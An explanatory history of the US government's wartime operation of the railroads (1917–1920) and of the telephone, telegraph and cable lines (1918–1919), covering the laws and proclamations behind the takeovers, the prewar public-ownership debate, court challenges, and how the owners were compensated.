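# Federal operation of US railroads and telephone lines in World War I and their return to private owners

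## Railroads, telephones and the case for public ownership before 1917

On 28 December 1917, almost nine months after it entered the First World War, the United States took possession of the country's main railroads. The government ran them for twenty-six months through a new agency, the United States Railroad Administration, under a Director General. The first was William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, and Walker Hines, a railroad executive, succeeded him in January 1919. The Navy had been running radio since April 1917, and in August 1918 the Post Office took over the telephone and telegraph lines for a year. The railroad, telephone and telegraph companies kept title to their property, were paid for its use and eventually got it back, although the Postmaster General and the railroad unions, among others, wanted the government to keep control. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo,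 2013) cites the statutes and proclamations behind most of these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April 1917 | The United States enters the war |
| 28 December 1917 | The government takes possession of the railroads, under a proclamation that President Woodrow Wilson issued two days earlier |
| 21 March 1918 | The Federal Control Act sets the terms for the railroads |
| 16 July 1918 | Congress authorizes the president to take over the wires |
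| 1 August 1918 | The Post Office takes over the wires |
| 11 November 1918 | The armistice ends the fighting |
| January 1919 | Hines succeeds McAdoo as Director General |
| 31 July 1919 | Federal operation of the wires ends |
| 24 December 1919 | Wilson announces that the railroads will go back on 1 March |
| 28 February 1920 | The Transportation Act sets the terms of the railroads' return |
| 1 March 1920 | The companies take back the railroads |

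### Regulating, operating and owning

A government regulates a business when it leaves the owners in charge but limits what they may do. A commission may refuse a price increase or forbid a merger, but the company still hires its own staff, chooses its investments and keeps the profit or bears the loss. A government operates a business when it takes possession and runs it. Its officials control prices and wages and the Treasury covers any losses, while the shareholders keep title and collect something like rent. Under public ownership, the government buys the property and pays the shareholders in cash or bonds.

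A government needs much less at the outset to operate a telephone network than to buy one. In 1913 a Post Office committee put the capitalization of the country's commercial telephone network at about $900 million, and it expected the government to spend several years selling bonds to pay for a purchase. To operate the same network in 1918, the government needed a resolution of Congress, a proclamation and a promise of compensation. But an operator without title must eventually return the property or persuade the legislature to buy it.

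Later writers often blur the distinction between government ownership and government operation. Janson and Yoo's subtitle calls the year of federal telephone operation an experiment with "Government Ownership", and the History.com article *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads* (2009) describes Wilson as announcing a nationalization. Prewar debaters barely considered operation without ownership. Judson (1914), in *Selected Articles on Government Ownership of Telegraph and Telephone*, a handbook for debaters, sorted telephone and telegraph systems into four classes: private ownership with practically no control, private ownership with regulation, government ownership with government management, and government ownership with private management under contract. The list omits private ownership with government management, which Wilson chose three years later.

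### The railroads

Railroads were the nation's largest industry, owned by many separate companies that often competed for the same freight. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate them and gave it power to set rates in 1906. Court decisions and further laws strengthened the commission up to 1913, according to an article in Financial History (2024), at a time when much of the public believed that the companies owed their position to abusive practices. The commission accepted that a railroad was entitled to a fair return but kept tight control of rates. When profits dropped between 1911 and 1913, the companies expected a general rate increase, but the commission refused it, according to the reference article *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

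War orders from Europe then filled the trains. In 1916 freight traffic, measured in tons carried one mile, rose 32 percent while revenue rose only 17 percent, according to Financial History. Revenue per ton-mile therefore fell by about a tenth, though operating income still rose 23 percent. By December shippers wanted 114,000 more freight cars than the railroads could supply. Railroads paid for cars and terminals largely by selling stocks and bonds, and investors had reason to be cautious because many lines had already gone into receivership, in which a court appoints a manager to protect a company's creditors. How much the commission was to blame for these problems is debatable. Janson and Yoo cite years of corporate mismanagement as a cause alongside restrictive rates.

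The companies could not easily solve the problem by working together. Under "pooling," competing railroads agreed to divide traffic or its proceeds among themselves. Before Congress banned the practice in 1887, the federal statistician Joseph Nimmo reported that railroad managers generally wanted a confederation "under governmental sanction and control" to apportion competitive traffic (quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*). The antitrust laws added a general prohibition on combinations among competitors. A railroad with a jammed line and a rival with spare track therefore had a legal reason not to cooperate. Congress suspended both sets of laws in the Federal Control Act, after the government had taken control of the railroads.

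Congress also raised the railroads' labor costs in 1916 with the Adamson Act, which increased train crews' pay by making eight hours their standard day. The law settled a labor dispute, as Groff (2021) notes in *The Railway Control Act*, but it also extended federal authority from the rates railroads could charge to the wages they had to pay their crews. The companies were in this position when wartime traffic clogged the eastern lines in 1917.

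### The telephone companies

The telephone industry was in much better health. Its largest firm was the Bell System, made up of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its operating companies. Bell had a monopoly until Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893. Thousands of rivals, known as independents, then set up exchanges, at first mostly in small towns and farm districts that Bell had ignored. Annual growth in the number of telephones rose from 6 percent to 20 percent. By 1902, Janson and Yoo report, more than half of all cities with over 5,000 people had competing companies, and by 1907 Bell's share of the country's telephones had dropped to about half.

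Competition between telephone companies limited whom their customers could call. Bell would not connect the independents to its long-distance lines, and subscribers to one local system could not call subscribers to the other. A 1910 magazine article, which Judson reprints, cites a count from eight large cities with rival systems. Only twelve users in a hundred paid for both, so the rest could not call some of their neighbors.

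Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, thought the solution was a single system. He bought competing independents that would sell and offered to divide territory with the others. He also took a stake of about 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and accepted government regulation of rates in exchange for having fewer competitors. Even so, the industry never came close to being one company. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), an essay by the economist Douglas Galbi, puts the number of telephone companies in 1918 at about 53,000, of which only around 1,100 took in as much as $10,000 a year.

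The independents complained to the Justice Department about Vail's purchases, and in 1912 the Attorney General asked Bell to pause them until after the presidential election. Wilson's administration settled the matter on 19 December 1913, when Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, sent the new Attorney General a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. It promised that Bell would sell its Western Union stock, stop acquiring competing lines and exchanges, and let the independents' subscribers make long-distance calls over its network. Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, called it "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" to accept competition, though the company was under antitrust pressure.

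Commentators disagree about how much the promises achieved. Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, called them a triumph for AT&T. Bell and the independents swapped territories until each had local monopolies, and independents that connected to Bell's long-distance lines had to use them wherever they could, which discouraged anyone from building a rival network. Janson and Yoo think the commitment slowed consolidation more than critics allow. The annual figures in History of Computer Communications give them some support. Bell bought 135,924 telephones from other companies in 1912, and between 19,000 and 35,000 in each of the next four years. But the drop came in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote his letter, and purchases jumped back to 131,853 in 1917, so the commitment protected the independents for a few years at best. Bell had remained free to buy companies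 with which it did not compete.

### The case for a postal telephone

Regulated private companies were unusual by world standards. Britain's Post Office had run the telegraph since 1870. According to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*, a British court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph, and in 1912 the Post Office bought the system of the National Telephone Company, the last large private carrier. That August, the British Postmaster General announced price cuts of 25 to 75 percent for off-peak long-distance calls. By 1913, according to Janson and Yoo, the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system.

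Public ownership also had respectable American backers. The Post Office had run the country's first telegraph line, between Washington and Baltimore, until 1847. In 1866 Congress reserved a right to buy telegraph lines at an appraised price, and in 1871 President Ulysses Grant recommended a postal telegraph. Members of Congress introduced more than seventy bills to create one, and committees reported favorably sixteen times, but none became law. The Union Labor Party's 1888 platform demanded public ownership of transportation too. In 1912 the Republican Postmaster General, Frank Hitchcock, again proposed government ownership of the telegraph, but President William Howard Taft publicly disagreed with him.

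Albert Burleson, whom Wilson made Postmaster General in 1913, took up the cause. In his first annual report, that December, he wrote that the telegraph was by nature a monopoly and that "unselfish interests" should therefore run it, which only government ownership could ensure. He extended the case to the telephone, writing that every argument for a public telegraph applied equally to telephones. A committee of his officials worked out the case in a report that he sent to the Senate in January 1914, and Judson reprints much of it.

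The officials began from the Constitution, which gives Congress power to establish post offices and post roads, and read this as covering every means of sending messages. They then argued that a single telephone system is cheaper because two in one town duplicate poles, wires and operators, and noted that Vail agreed. They wanted that system to be publicly owned because a private monopolist sets rates where profit is highest and has no reason to extend lines where they would lose money. The Post Office already served such places by charging uniform rates and requiring only that the service as a whole cover its costs. It also had 64,000 offices that could house switchboards.

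They concluded that Congress should declare a government monopoly of all electrical communication but buy only the telephone network, excluding the farmers' own lines, and license private companies to continue running the telegraph. They chose the telephone network because engineers could add telegraph service to its circuits for little more than the cost of the instruments, whereas most telegraph lines were single wires, many of them iron, and would need rebuilding to carry speech over long distances.

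Bell fought hard against public ownership. In AT&T's annual report for 1913, Vail conceded that the company was effectively a monopoly and said that all monopolies should be regulated. "Government ownership would be an unregulated monopoly," he wrote, as quoted in American Heritage's *The Business of America* (2025). This was his best argument, because a commission could overrule a company, but it was unclear who could overrule the Post Office. Bell also raised the fear, which Taft shared, that government employees could swing elections. It calculated that telephone, telegraph, railroad and postal workers together numbered about two million, and published the total alongside the winning margins in presidential elections. Seven of the nine elections since 1876 had been decided by fewer than 900,000 votes.

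Much of the rest of the debate was over statistics. Representative David Lewis of Maryland, Burleson's chief ally in Congress, claimed that Bell handled 58,000 calls a year per employee, against 149,000 in Norway. Bell's analysts checked his tables and found, for example, that he had left out 2,078 Dutch employees who did both postal and telegraph work. Counting them cut the Dutch figure for telegrams per employee by about a third. The analysts preferred to compare telephones per head. American cities with more than half a million people had 10.4 telephones per hundred inhabitants, and European cities of that size had 3.2. Counting errors cannot explain so large a difference, but the difference does not show that a private monopoly outperforms a public one. As Purple Motes points out, much of the American growth came from competition among private companies, which neither Bell nor Burleson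 valued.

Public ownership also faced a legal obstacle. Burleson believed that the 1866 act allowed him to buy telephone lines as well as telegraph lines. Charles Russell, a critic whose essay Judson includes, replied that the Supreme Court had held that the act did not cover telephone companies. He doubted that Congress had any peacetime power over local service, and in New York State more than 96 percent of telephone use on the main company's lines stayed within the state. There was little popular pressure for public ownership. Judson observed in 1914 that the initiative had come from the government itself and that the American people had not yet expressed an opinion.

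Wilson doubted the case for public ownership. He had written in his political science textbook, *The State*, that "Government regulation may in most cases suffice", because governments found it so hard to establish and maintain careful business management. He accepted direct administration only where regulation could not be made to work. Four days after Kingsbury's letter, Wilson met Burleson, who came away reluctant to press the matter. The commitment in the letter had given Wilson a way to deal with Bell through regulation, and William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* suspected that this was why Vail had accepted it so gladly.

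Burleson repeated the proposal in his annual reports, focusing for a time on Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Early in 1917, a House committee held hearings on taking over the telephones of Washington, D.C. In January 1918, a bill for permanent government operation of the whole telephone system died in committee, even though the federal government had already taken over the railroads.

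## How the president got the power to take over

Wilson could take over the railroads without asking Congress because a sentence in an army budget had given him the power almost sixteen months earlier. He needed a new law to take over the telephones and telegraphs, and he used it six days after signing it. Neither law required him to prove that a takeover was necessary. The evidence of necessity is much stronger for the railroads than for the telephones and telegraphs, and it is weakest for the ocean cables, which the Post Office took over after the fighting had stopped.

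### A clause in the army budget

The Army Appropriations Act of 29 August 1916, which Congress passed while the country was still at peace, mainly funded the army until the following June. One clause allowed the president, "in time of war", to "take possession and assume control" of any transportation system, acting through the Secretary of War. He could displace other traffic to move troops and war material, or use the lines for "such other purposes connected with the emergency as may be needful or desirable". The clause set no end date or terms of payment, and its only test of need was the existence of a war. The United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919) reprints it.

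An older law, which Congress restated in that year's naval budget, already gave the president a more limited power to make railroads carry military traffic first in war or when war threatened. But this priority only determined the order of shipments. The president could not use it to move freight from a jammed line to a competitor's empty one, and it became less useful as more shipments received it. During 1917, government departments claimed priority for so much freight that their claims interfered with one another.

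### The companies try to unify the lines

The railroad companies first tried to fix the problem themselves. In April 1917, days after the US declared war, their executives agreed to run the lines as a single continental system until the war ended. They put five executives in charge, who became known as the Railroads' War Board. The board could ask a railroad to lend its cars or send its freight by another company's route, but it had no legal authority to make the railroad comply, and the pooling and antitrust laws were still in force.

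That autumn, war freight clogged the eastern lines. It was heading for a few Atlantic ports faster than ships could carry it away, so loaded cars stood in yards and on sidings and held the freight there. Janson and Yoo describe the network as on the brink of collapse. Histories of the period commonly put the pile-up at about 180,000 freight cars above the normal number on eastern lines. Shippers elsewhere were short of cars because so many were stuck in the East waiting to be unloaded, and building more would have done little good until the terminals cleared.

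In early December the Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress that the railroads had to operate as a unit for as long as the war lasted. It said Congress could suspend the pooling and antitrust laws and lend the companies money so that they could unify themselves, or the president could take over. The commission offered the second option although it had no obvious interest in losing its authority to a new agency. Most commissioners did not insist on a takeover, but one, Charles McChord, thought that nothing else would work.

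Wilson chose federal operation and published his reasons with the proclamation. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson (1917) praised the executives' committee for its patriotism and ability, but said it had run into a problem it had no power to solve. Running the railroads as a single system meant "a serious dislocation of earnings", because a company that gave up traffic to a rival also gave up the income. The committee could neither change rates nor compensate the company that lost income. Several railroads had already suffered from following its orders.

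Wilson also had a financial reason. The railroads and the Treasury were both trying to borrow, and he wanted one person to keep their borrowing from conflicting. This was part of his case for appointing McAdoo, who would stay on as Secretary of the Treasury. Wilson added that the United States was the only great power in the war whose government had not yet taken such control.

The point about earnings explains why voluntary cooperation had stalled, but it does not quite prove that the government had to run the trains. Congress could have legalized a pool in which the companies shared their revenue, much as the commission had suggested. But many competing companies would have had to agree on their shares in midwinter, with the yards already full. A government guarantee of a fixed income for each company removed that dispute at once, because it no longer mattered to shareholders whose track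 carried the coal. The takeover also met little resistance. According to Janson and Yoo, the industry and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both supported it, the railroads partly because they had long wanted relief from competition.

### Seizure first, legislation afterwards

The proclamation of 26 December took effect at noon on the 28th. It covered every railroad in general transportation except street railways, along with the shipping lines, terminals, sleeping cars, grain elevators and warehouses that worked as part of the railroads. Wilson (1917) took possession through the Secretary of War, Newton Baker, as the 1916 clause required, and then handed the whole operation to McAdoo. Existing managers were to carry on, and federal and state regulations were to stay in force, until McAdoo, whose orders had "paramount authority", ordered otherwise.

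Congress had no part in the takeover. On 4 January 1918, Wilson asked a joint session for a law to regulate federal operation and guarantee the companies an income. He also asked for $500 million, according to *President Outlines Views in Address*, a newspaper report from that day. The Federal Control Act followed on 21 March. By then McAdoo had been running the railroads, the country's largest industry, for almost twelve weeks under one clause and a proclamation.

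The act treated the takeover as already done, describing the president as "having in time of war taken over" the railroads (U.S. Congress, 1918), and set out how he should pay for them. It kept the 1916 clause in force except where the new provisions changed it, and gave the president any further powers "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the act. Anyone who knowingly obstructed federal control faced a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both.

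The act suspended the pooling and antitrust laws only indirectly. Railroads remained subject to existing law except where it conflicted with the act or a presidential order, so McAdoo could direct rival railroads to cooperate without Congress repealing those laws. Pending antitrust cases were to continue, but the government could ask a judge to delay enforcing the ruling.

Congress could hardly have voted to undo the seizure in the middle of a war, but it did put limits on a power that had none. The act set an end date for federal control. In a closing section, Congress declared the act "emergency legislation" and said that nothing in it should count as "expressing or prejudicing the future policy" of the government on who should own or control the railroads. Supporters and opponents of public ownership could therefore both vote for it.

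### The wires

Commercial telephone and telegraph companies stayed in private hands that winter. The 1916 clause applied to transportation, and although the December proclamation covered the wires that railroads used to run their trains, it did not cover Western Union or the Bell System. People who wanted the Post Office to run the telephones argued that it made no sense for the government to run the railroads while private companies ran the wires, but this argument gave no evidence of an emergency.

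The Commercial Telegraphers' Union wanted Western Union to accept unionization, and the company refused. The union called a strike for 9 April 1918, then postponed it so that the War Labor Board, the government's wartime arbitrator, could try to settle the dispute. When that failed, the union set a new strike date of 8 July.

On 27 June, eleven days before the strike was due to begin, Representative James Aswell of Louisiana introduced a resolution allowing the president to take over the wires. In January he had sponsored the unsuccessful bill for permanent operation, but the new resolution applied only in wartime.

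Burleson argued for it the next day in a letter to Thetus Sims, chairman of the House commerce committee. He wrote that government control would stop spies from using the wires, that there was a threat of "paralysis of a large part of the system," and that no other country in the war entrusted its military communications to private companies.

None of these arguments did much to justify taking over the telephones. The other major countries did have publicly owned telephones, but they had made them public before the war, for peacetime reasons. The danger of paralysis came from the telegraph operators. As for spies, a takeover that kept the same employees at the same switchboards would not change who could listen in. A law against wiretapping and disclosing messages might help, and Congress passed one that October. Burleson, however, doubted that it could protect calls within a single state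 if the companies went back to private operation.

In a successful three-day test in May 1916, the Navy ran all communication between its ships and shore stations over AT&T's lines. According to Janson and Yoo, Navy captain David Todd disagreed with his superiors about taking over the wires. He argued that telephone and telegraph lines suffered less interference than radio and that their operating companies were more cooperative.

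The House committee heard no such doubts at its hearing on 2 July. The only witnesses were Burleson, Baker and the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, all known supporters of permanent control. Daniels told the committee that he wanted permanent government ownership and control of "telegraph, telephone, and all means of communication", in testimony that Purple Motes quotes.

The Senate committee did not hold full hearings either. On 9 July it heard one witness, Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union. Carlton saw no need to take over the telegraph and even less the telephone. He was hardly neutral, and he had said publicly that he would rather have the government take his company than give in to the union.

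Nobody from AT&T testified, and it is still unclear what the company wanted. Kingsbury, the vice president who had negotiated the 1913 commitment, later said he had tried to get into both hearings but both committees turned him away. According to company legend, Vail told Wilson early in 1918 that since Wilson had taken the railroads, he might as well take the telephones too. Either story could be true, or the company could have been divided.

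In the House debate, Representative Martin Madden of Illinois complained that the president had not asked for the power himself, and remarked that everybody knew Postmaster General Burleson was "a 'bug' on Government ownership". But he conceded that if Wilson said he needed any power to win the war, no member would refuse it. The resolution's supporters then produced a letter in which Wilson endorsed Burleson's arguments, and the House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4. The lopsided vote seems to have expressed confidence in the president, as Madden had more or less told the House it would, rather than a considered judgment about telephones.

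Supporters also presented the power as a precaution. Sims told the House that the president might need it "at any moment" and should have it ready. Aswell called the fear of permanent public ownership ill founded. Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph operators struck. The argument for a standby power was reasonable, because a strike could cut off military messages within hours, Congress was about to go into recess, and nobody wanted to recall it to pass a law.

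But the union called off the strike at the request of the Secretary of Labor, after the House had voted on the resolution and before the Senate did. The Senate debated it angrily, postponed its recess to finish, and passed it anyway. Wilson signed it on 16 July and on 22 July announced that he was taking "each and every telegraph and telephone system" in the country, effective at midnight on 31 July.

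The resolution allowed the president to act whenever he should "deem it necessary for the national security or defense". His proclamation (President of the United States, 1918) repeated that phrase and gave no further reason. It did not mention a strike, and it made no argument about earnings like the one he had made in December. The dispute at Western Union was still unsettled, so another walkout was possible. That would have been a reason to take one telegraph company, or perhaps all of them, but it would not explain why the government took every telephone company as well.

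Purple Motes concludes that no specific wartime need clearly justified taking over the telephones, and the record of the hearings and debates supports this. The railroad takeover came after eight months of failed voluntary cooperation and a report from the regulator, but nobody had shown that the telephone companies were failing to carry the government's calls.

The Post Office was also planning for long-term control. Its later account described a general expectation that control would last at least three years: one more year of war, a year until the proclamation of peace, and a year for settling up "should Congress at the close of the war require the return". The resolution did not provide for that third year, and the word "should" suggests that some officials hoped the lines would never be returned.

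### The ocean cables

The July resolution also covered marine cables, but Wilson did not take them over that summer. He issued a proclamation to do so on 2 November 1918, nine days before the armistice, but Burleson did not take possession until after the armistice. A court opinion dates the seizure to 16 November, while the Post Office's printed order is dated the 18th. The order's stated purpose was "to coordinate and unify these services", which Burleson had wanted to do with the wires since 1913.

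Critics accused the government of using a war power to get permanent control of electrical communication when the war was effectively over. Burleson (1918) gave them more reason to think so before the end of the month when, in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, he drafted a message for Wilson to send to Congress. In it, he warned that government control would end with the peace treaty "unless Congress takes immediate steps to provide otherwise", and urged Congress to keep the telephones and telegraphs and arrange to buy them.

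The draft is good evidence of what Burleson hoped to do with the wires he already had, but weaker evidence of his aims for the cables, because Wilson had signed the cable proclamation while the fighting was still going on. Burleson also had an operational argument for taking over the cables. One of the cable systems had recently broken down, and he wanted every telegraph company on land to be able to send its traffic over whichever cable was working.

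The Commercial Cable Company, which owned one of the two main systems, sued to get its property back. It argued that public operation could not be necessary because it was already giving the best service the cables could provide, and that any need had ended with the armistice. The federal judge Learned Hand (1919) dismissed the suit in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same*. He accepted that, if the company's account of its service was true, "there was no public necessity" for the seizure. But he held that a court could not decide that question, because Congress had made the president's own conclusion the only condition. A judge had no power to interfere even if the president was wrong or was acting for purposes that Congress had not intended.

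Hand rejected the argument about the armistice, reasoning that an armistice only suspends hostilities. American troops were still in occupied Germany and in Russia, and the president still commanded them. He was also about to negotiate a peace, and he needed fast, secret communication with places nobody could list in advance. This is probably the best argument for taking the cables in November 1918, though the detailed version came from the judge, months later.

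The company appealed, but the government returned the cables before the appeal was decided, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated the case as moot in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* (1919). A week earlier, the Court had dealt with the same issue in a dispute over telephone charges, *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), and upheld the July resolution under Congress's war power. It left the executive to decide whether conditions had justified the takeover and whether its own motives were proper. After that, owners could challenge in court how much the government paid them, but not whether it had needed their property.

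### When the powers would end

Congress tied the end of both powers to a peace treaty. Section 14 of the Federal Control Act let the government keep the railroads during the war and for "a reasonable time thereafter", up to "one year and nine months next following the date" on which the president proclaimed "the exchange of ratifications of the treaty of peace". The July resolution used the same proclamation but allowed no extra time: control of the wires "shall not extend beyond the date of the proclamation".

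The time limit for the railroads therefore could not start running until the governments had signed a treaty, the Senate had approved it, the two sides had exchanged ratifications, and the president had proclaimed the exchange. Both limits were maximums. The president could return all the railroads at any time, but after 1 July 1918 he needed the owners' agreement to return some and keep others. Burleson could release any telephone or telegraph company by order.

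Later accounts often misstate the time limit on federal control of the railroads. Janson and Yoo count the 21 months from the end of hostilities, which would have put the deadline in August 1920. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation’s railroads* (2021) counts them from a peace treaty signed by the United States, which would have put it in March 1921. In his December 1918 message to Congress, Wilson expected the power to expire in January 1921. That date fits the statute's wording only if the two sides had exchanged ratifications by about April 1919.

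Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919, but the Senate refused its consent that November and again the following March. The United States made a separate peace with Germany in 1921, and President Harding proclaimed the exchange of ratifications that November. Read literally, the July 1918 resolution would have let the government hold the telephone lines until then. The Federal Control Act would have let it hold the railroads until August 1923, if a court accepted so long a delay as "reasonable". The government returned the telephone lines in July 1919 and the railroads in March 1920, before either limit took effect.

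## What the owners were paid

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Congress set a formula for compensating the railroads. It left the amount for the wires to the president, and Burleson's department bargained with the larger companies one at a time. Both arrangements guaranteed the owners an income, with the government bearing the risk that the lines would earn less.

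### The standard return

When Wilson took the railroads, he promised that the government would keep the property in good repair and pay each company its average net income for the three years to June 1917. Congress wrote both promises into the Federal Control Act. In ordinary cases, the most the president could agree to pay a company for each year of federal control was its standard return:

*standard return = (income in 1914–15 + income in 1915–16 + income in 1916–17) ÷ 3*

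Each year ran from July to June. "Income" here means railway operating income, which is a railroad's revenue minus running costs and ordinary taxes, adjusted for the rents that railroads paid each other for cars and shared track. A company paid its bondholders from this income, then its shareholders if anything was left. The Interstate Commerce Commission calculated the average, and neither side could dispute its figure when making an agreement.

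Suppose a railroad earned $10 million, $13 million and $16 million in the three base years. Its standard return is the average, $13 million a year. If the line nets only $4 million under federal operation, the owners still get $13 million, and the Treasury pays the other $9 million. If it nets $20 million, the owners get $13 million and the government keeps $7 million. The shareholders get $3 million less than the railroad earned in its latest base year, but they no longer lose money when wages rise or when the Director General sends their freight over a rival's track.

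The standard return for all the railroads came to roughly $900 million a year. McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, put the face value of the country's railroad bonds and stock at about $19.6 billion, so the government was paying around 4.6 percent of that value a year. The comparison is rough because his count of 2,905 companies included small lines that the government soon gave back.

The companies had to pay the new federal war taxes out of this money, and they could not pay dividends above their regular rate for the base years without the president's approval. The payment was also fixed in dollars while prices were rising. Rising prices did not change what a company owed its bondholders, but its shareholders' dividends bought less each year.

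Congress put $500 million into a revolving fund, to which any operating surplus would be added. The Director General could use the fund to cover losses, pay owners, buy equipment and lend the companies money for improvements. The $500 million alone would have covered less than seven months of the standard return, so the plan depended on the railroads earning most of what the government owed their owners.

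### Refusing the terms

A company had to accept federal control, but it could refuse the payment the president offered and have the courts decide the amount. Congress limited that offer to the three-year average. The reference article *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)* is imprecise in describing Congress as setting just compensation at that average.

While the president and the company disagreed over the amount, the president could pay the company up to 90 percent of the estimate, or $11.7 million a year in the example. If the company took this money, it accepted all the act's other terms. Three referees appointed by the Interstate Commerce Commission would then hear the claim and report a figure, and the president could settle for anything up to that figure. If the two sides still disagreed, either could go to the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal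 government. The court would presume that the referees were right unless someone proved otherwise. After the ruling, the government had to pay any amount still owed, or the company had to repay any excess, with 6 percent interest either way.

Some companies had good reason to object to the average. A railroad might have spent the base years in receivership, or have just built a yard that had not yet brought in traffic. Congress let the president agree on a different sum if such conditions made the average "plainly inequitable".

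Negotiating a standard contract took most of 1918. In September, McAdoo reported that agreement was near and blamed neither side for the delay. He had made the managers who ran the trains give up their company posts, which left the remaining company officers free to bargain for the owners. The final version is dated 22 October, less than three weeks before the armistice.

Under the contract, which the United States Railroad Administration printed in its bulletin of laws and orders, a company that signed gave up every other claim over the takeover, including any claim for business it lost when the Director General diverted its traffic. Giving up the claim for lost business was a real concession, because shippers who got used to a rival's line might stay with it after the war. In exchange, the Director General paid the standard return every quarter and covered the lawsuits and fines that arose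 from federal operation. He could deduct the cost of improvements from the payments, but usually not if this would make the company miss its regular bond interest. He also agreed to avoid interrupting regular dividends unnecessarily.

The companies bore some risk on improvements. The Director General could order a railroad to build track or buy locomotives, lend it the money and charge it the cost. The government paid the company interest on the new property while federal control lasted. Afterwards the company kept both the property and the debt, and it could not claim a loss on the ground that wartime prices had made the work expensive.

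### The repair bill

The government had to return each railroad "in substantially as good repair" and with substantially as complete equipment as when federal control began. This was much harder to measure than income. Under the act, the accountants had to consider what the company had spent on upkeep in the base years, the property's condition at the start and end of that control, and any other relevant facts.

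Rising prices made past spending a poor guide to upkeep. If a company had spent $5 million a year on upkeep before the takeover and the Director General spent the same amount in 1919, he bought fewer crossties and hours of labor. The company could say that he had let the line run down, and he could answer that he had spent as much as its own managers. They also couldn't easily check the property against its original condition, because the Interstate Commerce Commission was still valuing the country's railroads.

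The contract required the Director General to return supplies equal in quantity, quality and usefulness to those he had received, and to pay for anything missing at prices on the day he returned the line. He could therefore owe more in 1920 for coal or rails he had used in 1918 than they had cost at the time.

The railroad companies claimed hundreds of millions of dollars for neglected upkeep. Settling the claims took years after the government returned the railroads, and the companies accepted far less than they had asked for.

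### The Bell contract

The July 1918 resolution entitled telephone and telegraph companies to just compensation, in an amount the president would determine, but gave Burleson no formula for calculating it. A company that disagreed with the amount could take three-quarters of it and sue for more.

AT&T drafted the terms of its contract after long discussions with Burleson and submitted them on 4 October 1918. He accepted them the next day. *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), a staff investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, which by then regulated interstate telephone service, reprints the contract and many of AT&T's internal letters about it.

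The Bell contract based compensation on what the company paid its investors, rather than on its past earnings as the railroad formula did. The Post Office agreed to cover the interest on the Bell System's debt and the dividends on its publicly held stock, at the average rate for 1915 to 1917. AT&T had paid $8 a share in each of those years, so its shareholders continued to receive $8. Interest and dividends for the whole Bell System came to $65,148,641 a year, and the Post Office also had to pay the cost of any new capital raised at its request.

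It also agreed to continue two charges that Bell had long made in its own accounts. The first was a license fee of 4.5 percent, which the local operating companies paid to AT&T for telephone instruments, patents, research and engineering advice. If AT&T collected the fee on all of the Bell System's roughly $348 million in telephone revenue under federal operation, it came to nearly $16 million. The second was depreciation, the money a company sets aside each year to replace equipment as it wears out. The contract set this at 5.72 percent of the book value of the plant, excluding land and a few other items. Any depreciation money left after paying for replacements was spent on new Bell plant, which the companies owned.

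Burleson took on nearly all the liabilities of running the system. He promised to pay operating expenses and any judgments or fines arising from operations, and to protect the companies from losing franchises because of federal control. He also had to reimburse Bell for its taxes, including war taxes, which the railroad contracts excluded. In return, the government could use $12 million of Bell's working capital without interest, and Bell's patents for as long as federal control lasted.

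Bell's executives were delighted with the contract. Hunt Chipley, a lawyer at one of the southern companies, called it "a distinct triumph for Mr. Vail." The general counsel of the Mountain States company was "deeply impressed." In November, AT&T's general counsel, N. T. Guernsey, urged that the president formally approve it without delay "for reasons that are obvious."

Bell had to wait for some of its money. Congress had not given Burleson a revolving fund, so he had to pay the companies out of telephone and telegraph revenue, which fell short. By March 1919 he was behind on payments, and AT&T's directors authorized advances to the operating companies. After the government returned the lines, AT&T calculated that it was still owed $13.4 million. Vail offered to take $9.3 million plus interest to avoid years of accounting, and Burleson accepted at the end of October 1919.

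Part of the reduction concerned a $1.6 million charge that the government thought it had paid twice. AT&T was apparently collecting a return on its investment in telephone instruments as well as the license fee that covered their use. Vail gave up the money without admitting that the charge was a duplicate. Maintenance caused no comparable dispute. Burleson reported in 1920 that the companies were satisfied with how he had maintained their property and had no outstanding maintenance claims.

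### Western Union and Postal Telegraph

During federal control, Burleson made agreements with 108 of the larger telephone and telegraph companies, which owned about 94 percent of the industry's property. He later offered most of the others terms on the same basis. By February 1921 the Post Office had settled with every sizable company, including Western Union, except the group that ran Postal Telegraph, Western Union's main competitor. Only six small companies were still refusing their awards, which totaled $3,298.62.

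Postal Telegraph belonged to the Mackay companies. Their head, Clarence Mackay, also ran the Commercial Cable Company, which had sued over the seizure of the ocean cables. Burleson judged $1,680,000 a year to be fair compensation for the land lines, based on the companies' sworn reports of their capital and income. Mackay rejected this and claimed the whole $3,803,393 that the system had netted under federal control.

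Postal Telegraph had earned $2.1 million more than its award, and on the principle used for the railroads, that surplus belonged to the government. Mackay's companies already had the money and refused Burleson's written demand for it, so the government had to sue. Compensation for a taking normally depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. Burleson's position was therefore strong if the extra income came from federal operation, and weaker if Postal Telegraph would have earned it anyway.

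### Were the terms too generous?

The railroad owners had several reasons to accept. The government already had their lines, so refusing could change only what they were paid. Costs were rising, and the Interstate Commerce Commission had been slow to allow higher rates. A fixed income appealed to companies that expected their profits to fall, and even more to their bondholders, who had little to gain from a good year.

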